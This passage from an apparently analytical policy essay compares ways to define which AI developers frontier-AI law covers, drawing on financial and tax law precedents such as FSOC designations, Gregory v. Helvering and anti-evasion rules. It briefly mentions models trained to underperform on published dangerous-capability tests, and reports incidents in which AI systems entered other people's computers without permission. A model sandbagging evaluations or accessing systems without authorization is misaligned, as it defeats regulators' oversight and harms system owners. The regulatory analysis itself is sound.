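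Their main reason is that some of the danger comes from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one is a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Testing each model alone could miss what the pair can do.

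Covering the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered developer report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. It might also have to report any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whatever it calls the result. As a covered company, Anthropic would also have to report on Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

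They point out that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, while a spending trigger would not. Legislators would also have to revise a spending trigger less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do.

They also describe a hybrid, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. California's law does this only in part, since many of its duties still attach to particular models.

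The federal FRONTIER Act also counts spending, and its upper tiers have a revenue condition. A lab that spends $1.2 billion in a year and sells nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test but not that condition. A company with $100 million in sales that spends $400 million a year would reach the bill's large-developer tier after three years but would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test.

### Small teams, affiliates and spin-offs

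If a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, a company with modest staff costs could complete several in a year and remain exempt under the billion-dollar threshold. Z.AI, whose 2025 revenue was about a tenth of the threshold, would probably be exempt too, even though its GLM-5.3 model is reportedly skilled at hacking. A small team that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model would spend far less still.

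Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, but reply that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer beyond protecting critical infrastructure and perhaps restricting the possession of powerful models, though they think such restrictions could threaten personal liberty. They were writing about a future risk, but the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models has since narrowed to several months, so the objection has more force now.

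A developer might instead divide its research among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each would all fall below the threshold, even though the group spends $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to recognize this tactic, since other fields of law have tests for companies under common control and there would be few AI developers to watch. However, the sample statute refers only to an "individual or entity", so legislators would need to add a rule that covers corporate groups.

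Genuine spin-offs are harder to cover. If the same developer splits into two independent companies that spend $600 million each, both are exempt because nobody controls both. Each company can also keep a copy of the developer's best model.

A statute that uses a spending threshold also has to specify how spending is counted. A company that buys $2 billion of chips could record the whole amount in the first year, which makes it a covered developer for one year, or record $400 million a year over five years, which may never make it one. Auditors are used to such questions, which is an advantage of spending over compute as a measure.

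### Four financial companies

American financial law has gone further by listing individual companies against their will. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance subsidiaries before the financial crisis, but another part of the group sold vast amounts of protection against defaults on mortgage securities. The government had to commit up to $182 billion to rescue AIG.

In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a non-bank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Under its original guidance, the Council first used a public numerical screen to select companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied these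 companies, first using public information and later using their own data. A company could contest a proposed designation at a hearing. Designation required a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's, and the company could challenge it in court.

| Company | Designated | Released | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after it had sold businesses and cut its debt |
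| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it had more than halved its assets |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, though it had not shrunk |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Federal court ruling |

MetLife won because the judge found that the Council had departed from its own guidance without saying so, and had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In its guidance, the Council had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and asked only how much damage would follow. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018.

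A body that designated AI developers would find the same challenge harder to answer. Past insurer failures provide some basis for estimating how likely another is, but nobody can say with much confidence how likely a given lab is to cause a catastrophe. If the law requires that estimate, a developer that contests its designation in court has a good chance of winning. Legislators could avoid this by stating that the possible scale of harm is enough to justify designation.

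Prudential's release is the least reassuring of the four. The company's total assets were larger in 2018 than when the Council designated it. The Council cited new analysis and the strength of existing state supervision. But its membership had also changed with the administration, and the earlier Council seems unlikely to have voted the same way.

### Was GE Capital's exit a failure?

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, had over $500 billion in assets at the end of 2012. It had relied on emergency government support in the financial crisis because it funded much of its lending with short-term borrowing. By mid-2016 it had moved away from short-term funding, given up its US deposit-taking banks and stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. It left the rule's scope by shrinking, which could look like a failure of the rule.

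GE Capital escaped the requirement by getting rid of much of its risk, which was closer to the rule's purpose than using a conduit, which let a bank avoid the capital requirement while keeping the risk. The Council had designated GE Capital because its failure could have spread to other institutions, and by 2016 that danger was much smaller.

Some of GE Capital's lending moved to new owners. Wells Fargo bought about $30 billion of GE's commercial loans and leases, which brought them under bank rules. Canada's public pension investor bought GE's Antares business, which lends to companies owned by private equity funds and stayed outside those rules. But Antares alone was far less of a threat to the financial system than GE Capital had been.

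Designation may not have been the main cause either. General Electric had been shrinking its finance business since the crisis and wanted to return to industry. It announced the big sale in April 2015, three months before the Federal Reserve finalized the standards that GE Capital would have to meet. The prospect of those standards probably sped up the decision, but GE might have made a similar sale anyway because investors disliked the business.

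The same exit would be less welcome in AI. Splitting a lender into ten parts reduces the damage any one failure can do, because each part has a tenth of the debts, but if a lab is split, every successor can hold a complete copy of its model. If a developer fell below a spending threshold by selling its research division, that would remove a danger only if the rule also covered the buyer or the dangerous capability were gone too.

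### What a list needs

The first requirement is a way to bring a company under the rules without its consent. A numerical screen like the Council's works well if it only selects companies for a closer look. It can then be broad, selecting any company that meets one of several measures, such as a lab that spends little but whose model does well in a hacking test.

The procedure needs notice, a hearing, written reasons and a right of appeal, or the first designation will probably fail in court. It also needs deadlines. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of review, and the final decision came 17 months later. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of

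2^(17/8) ≈ 4.4

over that time. An AI regulator working at the Council's pace would often finish its review of a developer after several others had caught up. Requiring the developer to keep records and report incidents while the review is under way would limit the cost of delay.

Regulators need two rules to deal with corporate groups. The first would add together the spending and models of all companies under common control. The second would cover any spin-off or buyer that receives a covered developer's model weights, at least until the regulator has reviewed it, even if the company is too small to meet any entry test.

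Release from designation should depend on whether the danger has fallen. The Council had to review each designation every year, which gave GE Capital a reason to shrink and a route to release once it had. Before releasing an AI developer, the regulator would need to establish where its most capable models had gone and who could still run them. It should also have to publish the facts that had changed, so that a release like Prudential's could not rest mainly on a change in the voting members.

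## Substance-over-form tests and anti-evasion clauses

Adding together companies under common control closes one known loophole. Legislators cannot foresee every loophole, so tax and financial law also have more general tools. A substance-over-form test classifies an arrangement by what it does rather than by its label or structure. Other clauses apply a rule to people who have arranged their affairs to stay outside it. Lawyers usually call these anti-avoidance rules if they target lawful arrangements and anti-evasion clauses if they target unlawful ones.

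| Tool | Question | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gregory* test | Was this the kind of transaction the statute meant? | What the parties did and what it achieved | Tax authority, then a court |
| Economic substance, 26 U.S.C. 7701(o) | Did anything change apart from tax, and was there a substantial reason apart from tax? | Cash flows, planning documents | Tax authority, then a court |
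| Consolidation accounting | Who controls the vehicle and gains or loses from it? | Contracts, management rights | The company and its auditor, then the securities regulator |
| Basel step-in guidelines | Would the bank rescue the vehicle without having to? | Branding, past support, investors' expectations | The bank, then its supervisor |
| Swap rule, 17 CFR 1.6 | Did someone wilfully use activity abroad to evade US rules? | Internal messages, advice to customers | The regulator, then a court |
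| Cash structuring, 31 U.S.C. 5324 | Did someone split up cash transactions to avoid a bank's report? | Pattern of deposits, statements | A judge or jury |

### Six days in September 1928

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, Monitor Securities. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company on 18 September 1928, had her company transfer the shares to it three days later, and dissolved it on 24 September, which left her with the shares. The new company did nothing else. She sold the shares for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of only $76,008, after deducting part of their original cost.

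The US tax code exempted share distributions made as part of a corporate reorganisation, and Evelyn Gregory's steps matched the definition word for word. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court nevertheless held that no reorganisation had taken place. The justices accepted that she had every right to reduce her tax by lawful means, and they put her motive aside. They ruled against her because she had not reorganised any business, which was what the statute was about.

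The Second Circuit had reached the same result in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), but it conceded that the room for interpretation shrinks as a statute becomes more detailed. This makes substance-over-form arguments harder to apply to compute thresholds, because "more than 10^26 operations" is about as detailed as a legal definition can be. A developer that trains with 9 × 10^25 operations and reports that total honestly has really used fewer. Its position differs from Gregory's, because her paperwork described a reorganisation that had not happened.

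### The economic substance test

Congress put a version of the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. A taxpayer who fails either test owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% without adequate disclosure, and good faith is generally no defence, as Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026) explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*.

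The government won under this test in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had found a mismatch between two parts of the 2017 tax reform. Its advisers drafted 16 versions of a plan called Project Soy, which the company carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of paper earnings in a Belgian company it controlled. In the fourth, Liberty Global sold its stake in that company to its own British parent and used the paper earnings to shelter a $2.4 billion gain. It then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

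Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued that the doctrine did not apply, because it had followed the code's mechanics and because some steps, such as choosing a company's legal form, were ordinary business decisions. Two of the three judges disagreed and treated the four steps as one transaction. They reasoned that tax advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by adding an ordinary step.

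The third judge, Allison Eid, objected that the statute covers only transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant". She took that to mean cases where the tax provision uses terms that depend on economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". She pointed to *Cottage Savings*, in which the Supreme Court in 1991 allowed a savings institution to deduct losses from a sale it had made to generate them. The sale barely affected the institution's economic position, but nobody disputed that the losses were real.

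Efficient training is more like *Cottage Savings* than *Gregory*. The developer may be pleased to fall below a threshold, but it has really saved compute. Dividing one training run between two sister companies is more like the six-day company in *Gregory*, because the split changes only who appears to have done the work.

### Control and unwritten promises

Accountants faced a similar problem after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had kept debts in vehicles outside its own accounts. A 2003 US standard required a company to consolidate a vehicle, or include it in its own accounts, if the company would bear most of the vehicle's expected losses. Sponsors of conduits avoided this by selling an outside investor a small note that absorbed the first losses, which the sponsors estimated were most of the expected losses. The sponsor could then leave the conduit out of its accounts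 while remaining exposed to a rare, very large loss.

The standard-setter replaced this calculation in 2009 with a test of control. A company now consolidates a vehicle if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's performance and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Citigroup added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet when the change took effect in January 2010, much of it credit card loans. The new test requires more judgement but is harder to get around, because a sponsor that gives up control of a vehicle also gives up much of the reason for having it.

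Banks sometimes rescue vehicles that they don't consolidate and have no contractual duty to support. In late 2007, for example, HSBC and Citigroup took on structured investment vehicles with about $45 billion and $49 billion of assets, largely to protect their reputations and their relations with investors. In its 2017 guidelines on step-in risk, the Basel Committee tells banks to look for vehicles that they might feel obliged to rescue in this way. The signs include the bank's name on the product and a history of support. Each bank assesses itself and reports to its supervisor.

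The Committee had earlier considered a capital charge for such vehicles, but the final guidelines impose no automatic charge. They help supervisors notice the risk but don't guarantee that anyone will hold capital against it. The same kind of evidence could be useful in AI. If a large lab supplies a supposedly independent start-up with engineers, chips and a promise to pay its legal costs, a regulator has good reason to ask whether the start-up is training the lab's model.

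### Proving that someone meant to evade

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments linked to something like an interest rate or the price of a commodity. Rule 1.6 of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) (*Anti-evasion*, Code of Federal Regulations) prohibits wilfully evading the commission's swap rules through activities outside the United States. The form and label of a contract or company do not by themselves determine whether evasion occurred. Offshore activity carried out to evade the swap rules is also subject to them.

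The CFTC adopted the rule in 2012 and first charged a violation of it in 2023, against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The evidence was unusually good, according to Johnson (2023), a CFTC commissioner, in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC’s Landmark Resolution of Charges*. Binance had announced that it could not serve Americans, yet nearly 20% of its customers were in the United States. It advised customers on using software to hide their location. When it identified customers as American by their internet addresses, it only had them confirm in a pop-up window that they were somewhere else.

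Binance agreed to give up $1.35 billion of its gains and pay a penalty of the same size. Because it settled, we can learn little from the case about how a court would treat a more careful company. The CFTC has a lower standard for people who avoid sending swaps through a clearing house. Recklessness is enough under another of its rules, *Prevention of evasion of the clearing requirement and abuse of an exception*.

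The ban on structuring cash transactions is the closest precedent for a compute threshold because it protects a simple reporting rule triggered by a number. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and 31 U.S.C. 5324 makes it a crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a casino to pay a debt and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

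The lower standard created the opposite problem. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from the account of Terry Dehko, a grocer in Michigan who often deposited slightly less than $10,000. His insurance covered cash in the shop only up to $10,000, so he deposited it before it reached that amount. The government eventually returned the money. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general reviewed a sample of such seizures and found that the money had been earned legally in about 91% of the cases where it could determine the source. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. An AI regulator that inferred a motive from a compute total of 9.5 × 10^25 would risk repeating the IRS's mistake.

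### What AI law already has

As enacted, California's SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but does not clearly combine their compute. If two subsidiaries each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but arguably neither company is a frontier developer. The group's revenue would then be irrelevant, because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers. A court might well treat the two subsidiaries as one developer, although the statute does not require this.

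California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert". It would also have directed courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would have undermined the penalties. SB 53 has neither provision.

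The EU's cumulative counting deals with the divided run more directly, because it includes the compute used to train any reused parameters, whoever trained them. SB 1047's rule on covered derivatives applied only to copies of a model, so it would have missed a distilled student model, whose parameters are newly trained. The bill also required a developer to plan for the possibility that its model could help someone create another covered model, but a student model below the thresholds would not have counted as one.

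### An illustrative clause

These provisions each deal with a particular arrangement. A more general clause for a law with a compute threshold might read as follows:

> A company owes the duties of a covered developer for a model that meets any of three tests, even if the company's own compute total for the model is below the threshold. The model meets the purpose test if the company arranged the model's training, ownership or release mainly to avoid those duties. It meets the control test if the total passes the threshold once the regulator adds all the compute that companies under common control, or working to a shared plan, used to train the model. It meets the functional equivalence test if a covered developer, its affiliate, or a company acting under a private agreement with either made the model from a covered model's parameters or outputs and offers it as a replacement, and the two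 models perform about equally on published tests of dangerous capabilities.

Any one of the three limbs would be enough. With a threshold of 10^26, they apply to four cases like this:

| Case | Purpose | Control | Functional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two affiliates each do half of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 | Only with proof of motive | Yes | No |
| A lab distills its covered model and sells the student as a replacement | Probably not | No | Yes, if the test results are close |
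| A start-up trains efficiently from scratch with 8 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| An unconnected company fine-tunes an open-weight covered model with 2 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

The regulator could prove its case on the divided run with ownership records and cloud bills, without having to prove why the group split the work. The phrase "shared plan" extends the control part of the test to independent companies that agree to train a model in turns. The test would not cover two affiliates that each trained a separate model with 6 × 10^25 operations, because the threshold applies to the compute used to train one model.

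The distilled replacement is harder because someone has to decide what "about equally" means. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 91% as high as its teacher in mathematics and 87% as high in both science and coding. It would match the teacher only in mathematics if the law required 90% of the teacher's score, but in all three subjects if the law required 85%. Those tests do not measure dangerous capabilities, so a regulator would need others. A lab could stay outside the limb by removing dangerous knowledge from the student, which would be a good outcome. But it could also train the student to do badly only on the published tests, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret.

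Evidence that a student model replaces its teacher should be easier to find, because a lab that retires the teacher and moves its customers to the student will normally have announced the change. If the lab keeps selling both, and customers use the student only for simple tasks, the student is probably not a replacement.

The equivalence limb doesn't cover the start-up because it requires a link to a covered model. Without that requirement, it would cover any efficient newcomer that caught up with an older covered model. That might be justified, since the newcomer's model could be just as dangerous, but the law would then regulate capability rather than threshold avoidance. Legislators who want that should say so openly and adopt a rule based on the activity or hazard.

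The word "private" in the clause excludes companies that only fine-tune an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads such a model accepts a public licence, so a clause covering all licensees would turn thousands of small companies into covered developers. If the original lab secretly paid the fine-tuner to finish the model, the control limb would apply, because they would be working to a shared plan. The same limits also exclude a company that distills someone else's model without permission. Covering that company would be reasonable in principle, but it may be abroad and may not know how much compute was used to train the original model.

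### When the cheaper option is also the exempt one

The purpose limb seems to address avoidance most directly, but it is probably the weakest of the three. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 2 × 10^26 costs $200 million and one of 9 × 10^25 costs $90 million. A developer that can get the same model from the smaller run saves $110 million. Even if complying with the law would have cost another $5 million, a sensible manager would have chosen the smaller run without that extra saving.

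This developer would pass both parts of a test modelled on economic substance, because it is $110 million better off and saving that money is a substantial purpose. Conduits are different, because a bank that had held full capital against them would have lost money. The CFTC recognised the problem when it adopted its swap rule, and said it would not treat a structure set up solely for a legitimate business purpose as wilful evasion and would judge mixed motives on the facts.

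Developers would also prepare their evidence in advance. Preng and colleagues already advise taxpayers to record genuine non-tax purposes at the time of a transaction. An AI company's lawyers would give similar advice, and the recorded reason for a smaller training run would usually be true.

The limb might still work where the saving is small and the timing is odd. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations but stops at 9.9 × 10^25, saving only $6 million of a $105 million budget. If internal messages showed that engineers wanted to continue and lawyers told them to stop, a regulator would have a case. But the developer might reply that the model had stopped improving, and companies would soon learn not to write such messages.

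Two identical models pose the same danger even if one developer wanted to avoid the rules and the other wanted to cut its electricity costs. Motive is therefore a poor way to decide which models need testing, though it is a good reason to punish someone who concealed facts. Regulators should rely mainly on the control and functional equivalence limbs and keep the purpose limb for unusual structures that nobody foresaw.

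### Notice before punishment

Eid mainly objected in the Liberty Global case that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to challenge transactions it disliked. Two more judges joined her in dissent when the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case in August (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) also warned that uncertainty remains because the court gave no test for when the doctrine is relevant. Five months before the April decision, the US Tax Court had held that relevance requires an inquiry separate from the two-part test, so companies cannot easily tell how the next court will approach the question.

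Jack Townsend, a tax lawyer, defends the majority in *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026). He argues that the 2010 statute left the older doctrine in place and only added rules about how to apply it. The majority also quoted a congressional report, which said such a doctrine is needed because no set of detailed rules can give the right result for every transaction that someone might devise. Liberty Global had followed the Treasury's plans to close the gap and knew that new regulations might apply retroactively.

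An AI developer acting in good faith could be in a worse position than Liberty Global, because it cannot know before training how close a student model's test scores will come to its teacher's. California's own criteria for revising SB 53's definitions favour triggers that a developer can check in advance and outsiders can verify. The control limb fits both criteria well. For functional equivalence, the law could solve the timing problem by attaching duties to the student's release instead of the start of its training, since the developer has the scores by the time of release.

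The penalties attached to an anti-evasion clause matter as much as its wording. In the Tax Court case, a doctor and his wife had paid $1.74 million in premiums to insurance companies they controlled. The court upheld about $397,000 in penalties, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Doctor Liable for Tax Penalties for Denied Micro-Captive Program* (2025). A penalty that ignores good faith would be a poor fit for a new AI clause whose meaning is unsettled. It would be fairer to apply the duties from the date of the regulator's decision and to fine only companies that hid facts or ignored an earlier ruling.

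Even without fines, a vague clause could discourage research. A university group might avoid distilling a powerful model to study how distilled models lose their safeguards, because it cannot afford a lawyer. A safe harbour, a set of facts that guarantees exemption, would help. It could cover models that never leave a research group, and companies whose corporate group has used fewer than 10^25 operations across all its models. A company might try to stay under this threshold too, but that would limit its whole group to about $10 million of training, which no leading lab would accept.

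Developers whose status is less clear could ask for an advance ruling. Under a CFTC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), anyone may ask the CFTC and the securities regulator for a joint interpretation of whether a contract is a swap. The IRS does not normally give advance rulings on whether the economic substance doctrine applies, which is a large part of why taxpayers find the doctrine so unsettling. An AI regulator should give such rulings, but it would need enough technical staff to answer before the developer's plans changed. It could publish each ruling without the company's name, so that others in the same position would not have to ask.

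Requiring developers to notify the regulator when they are near the threshold would give it information without forcing it to accuse anyone. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, treats a compute threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. On that view, a lighter duty just below the threshold makes sense. A developer planning to use more than 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, could send a short notice listing its compute total, how it counted that total, its corporate affiliates and any model whose parameters or outputs it will use. A covered developer would send the same notice before releasing a replacement, however little compute the replacement took.

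Tax law shows how to encourage such notices. On $1 million of unpaid tax, adequate disclosure cuts the economic substance penalty from $400,000 to $200,000. The Tax Court held that the disclosure must come with the tax return, according to the National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025). An AI law could similarly reduce fines for a company that gave notice before release, but not for one that waited until an investigation had begun.

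The notices would also show whether totals cluster just below 10^26. Some developers might stay below 5 × 10^25 to avoid filing one, but the notice is a short form, and few would find it worthwhile to give up half the compute that the main threshold allows.

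## Rules that follow the activity or the hazard

An anti-evasion clause would not cover a start-up that trains a dangerous model cheaply from scratch, because it hasn't evaded anything. A catch-all rule would, because it binds anyone who carries out an activity or creates a stated hazard, whatever their size or legal form. Financial regulators sum up this idea as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". The Financial Stability Board, a forum of central banks and regulators from the large economies, used that slogan for its 2023 framework on crypto-assets.

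### Minimum haircuts

A hedge fund that wants to buy bonds with borrowed money can hand the bonds to a lender, take cash for them and promise to buy them back later. This is a securities financing transaction. The lender asks for bonds worth somewhat more than the cash, and the haircut measures the difference:

haircut = (value of collateral − cash lent) ÷ cash lent

The haircut also limits how much the fund can borrow. With $4 million of its own money and a 4% haircut, the fund can borrow $100 million and hold $104 million of bonds. With a 1% haircut, it can borrow $400 million and hold $404 million. Lenders tend to accept small haircuts in good times and raise them when prices fall. If the haircut went from 1% to 4%, the fund would have to sell about three quarters of its bonds, probably while other funds were selling too.

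In 2014 the Financial Stability Board set minimum haircuts for loans of this kind to non-banks, and in 2015 it extended them to loans between non-banks. The minimums for corporate bonds range from 0.5% to 4%, depending on how long the bond has until it matures. The minimum depends on the collateral, so moving the loan from a bank to a finance company would not change it. In the Basel version, a bank that lends $100 against $101 of twelve-year corporate bonds has a haircut of 1%. This is below the 4% minimum, so the bank must calculate the capital it needs for the loan as if it held no collateral. That is $8 at a 100% risk weight, so the bank has a good reason to ask for $104 of bonds.

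The minimum haircuts still miss a fair amount of borrowing. They exempt government bonds, and American hedge funds often borrow against Treasury bonds with no haircut. They also exempt loans between banks and loans that go through a clearing house. Instead of borrowing, a fund can sign a total return swap, under which a bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses on to the fund. The investment firm Archegos built up most of its positions this way, and banks lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in 2021. The EU and the UK left the minimums out when they adopted the final Basel 3 standards.

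A rule about an activity also has a perimeter, because someone has to define the activity, but that perimeter is harder to cross. A bank could shorten a commitment by two days at no cost, whereas a fund that moves from loans to swaps needs a different contract with its own margin rules.

The same activity can also carry different risks at different firms, contrary to the slogan. A pension fund and a money market fund can make identical loans against identical bonds, but only the money market fund's investors can withdraw their cash the next day. Minimum haircuts limit the borrower's debt but do not protect the lender from a run, which is one reason regulators still need rules for particular kinds of firm.

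### Designating a model below 10^25 FLOP

AI law's nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power to place a model in the upper tier whatever its compute total. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act allows this for a model that is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
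- training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

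The annex sets no weights or minimum score for the criteria. The first three describe what went into the model, so they are evidence of danger only in the way that compute is. The last four relate more closely to the hazard, though the list does not name dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

DeepSeek's R1 is the sort of model for which this power exists. Its base model took only about a third of the threshold compute, but R1 had 671 billion parameters, strong test results and a very popular app. (R1 came out in January 2025, about half a year before the rules applied.)

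The European Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that later asks for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, according to the Commission's guidelines. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

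No designation of a model below the threshold appears to be public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so any such designation should eventually become visible. The power to designate these models therefore seems untested, and it depends on a small office noticing a model that nobody had to report.

A model below the compute threshold can also enter the upper tier without being designated. Under Article 51(1)(a), it belongs there as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But a company has to notify the Commission only when a model passes the compute threshold, or when a modification of a systemic-risk model is large enough to do so under the one-third test. Strictly speaking, a company with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that equals the best in the world would therefore have all the duties of the upper tier, but it would not have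 to notify anyone and might not know that those duties applied.

### California's baseline standards

On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations that would go beyond the state's compute and revenue tests. According to his summary, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that they would also need a checked plan for shutting down their models, and that state officials could order an emergency shutdown when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

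It matters who counts as an AI company. The summary's headline refers to "all AI developers", a smaller group than AI companies. Lindy, the start-up that moved to DeepSeek, runs its business on AI but did not develop the model. Testing at every stage would also be disproportionate for the smallest developers. At $1 per 10^18 operations, fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model cost about $770 on the earlier assumptions. If an independent test cost $50,000, that would be 65 times the cost of the fine-tuning.

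Companies would probably still have different duties under the recommendations. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, includes one from the auditing nonprofit AVERI, which agrees that a company with heavy research spending should count as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. That would cover a rich lab with no sales, and it implies that the state would keep an upper tier above the baseline. The baseline could then be short, requiring every company to keep a record of which model is in use, report serious incidents and not conceal test results.

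Newsom had already signed two laws that would supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who praised the report, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays the verifiers and who selects them. The precedent in finance is discouraging, because credit rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on standards and verification from January.

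### Incidents as a trigger

The summary also recommends wider incident reporting. Such a duty can follow the hazard more closely than any other rule, because the incident triggers it and nobody has to predict the incident. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting requirements, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

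SB 53 shortens its usual 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The law also exempts the reports from the state's public records act, according to the California Legislature's digest. This exemption should make companies more willing to be frank.

A rule without the compute threshold could require anyone who operates an AI system to report within 15 days of learning that it had entered someone else's computers without permission. It would have covered OpenAI in July after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic for its three incidents, regardless of how much compute their models used. The rule should apply to operators as well as developers, because the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what a copy has done. A small company would spend almost nothing on compliance unless it had an incident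 to report.

Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. For that purpose, a report about a small model may be more useful than one about a large model that officials are already watching. The weakness of a reporting duty is that reports come after the harm. The duty also needs a modest record-keeping rule, because a company that keeps no logs may never learn that it had anything to report.

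### Four ways to measure a hazard

To act before an incident, a regulator needs something to measure. The main candidate measures differ mostly in how early a result is available and who can afford to get it.

| Trigger | Earliest useful measurement | How a developer could game it | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Once the model is mostly trained | Test weakly, or train the model to fail published questions | High: specialists and many test runs |
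| Number of users | After release | Sell through resellers, or count only some users | Almost none |
| Degree of autonomy | When someone connects the model to tools | Have a person approve every step without reading it | Low for a list of permissions, high for tests of the model |
| Perplexity | During pre-training, with a forecast beforehand | Spoil the score without weakening the model | Under a dollar of computing, plus access to a test text |

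Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but the results depend on how hard the tester tries. In the *Large Language Monkeys* experiment, a coding model's score more than tripled when it was given more attempts. A law based on such a score could therefore cover or exempt the same model depending on how many attempts the test allowed. A capability trigger would also give developers a reason to want low scores, while most precautions against cheating are designed to detect inflated ones because developers usually want high scores.

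User numbers are easy to collect, but they measure exposure more than danger. They suit harms that grow with an audience, such as bad medical advice. They are a poor guide to hacking, where one user is enough to cause harm. They also leave out models in internal testing, which have no public users, and downloaded open-weight models, which have no registered users. Companies can also dispute the count in court. The EU's Digital Services Act has extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fashion retailer Zalando had about 83 million, but argued that only about 31 million should count, because the rest bought Zalando's own goods rather than other sellers'. It lost in the EU's General Court in 2025.

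Autonomy can mean what a model can do without help, which takes a capability test to establish, or what an operator allows it to do, which can be checked in the settings. A rule based on the second meaning would work much like a minimum haircut. Suppose a law required anyone who lets an AI system change other people's data or spend money without approval to keep logs and have a way to stop the system. The law would cover a company that sells someone else's fine-tuned model as an agent, which the compute rules miss. Operators might respond with meaningless approvals, such as having an employee click "yes" 2,000 times a day, so the rule would have to require that reviewers have enough time and information to refuse.

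### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p_i, then over N tokens its average loss and perplexity are

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

perplexity = e^L

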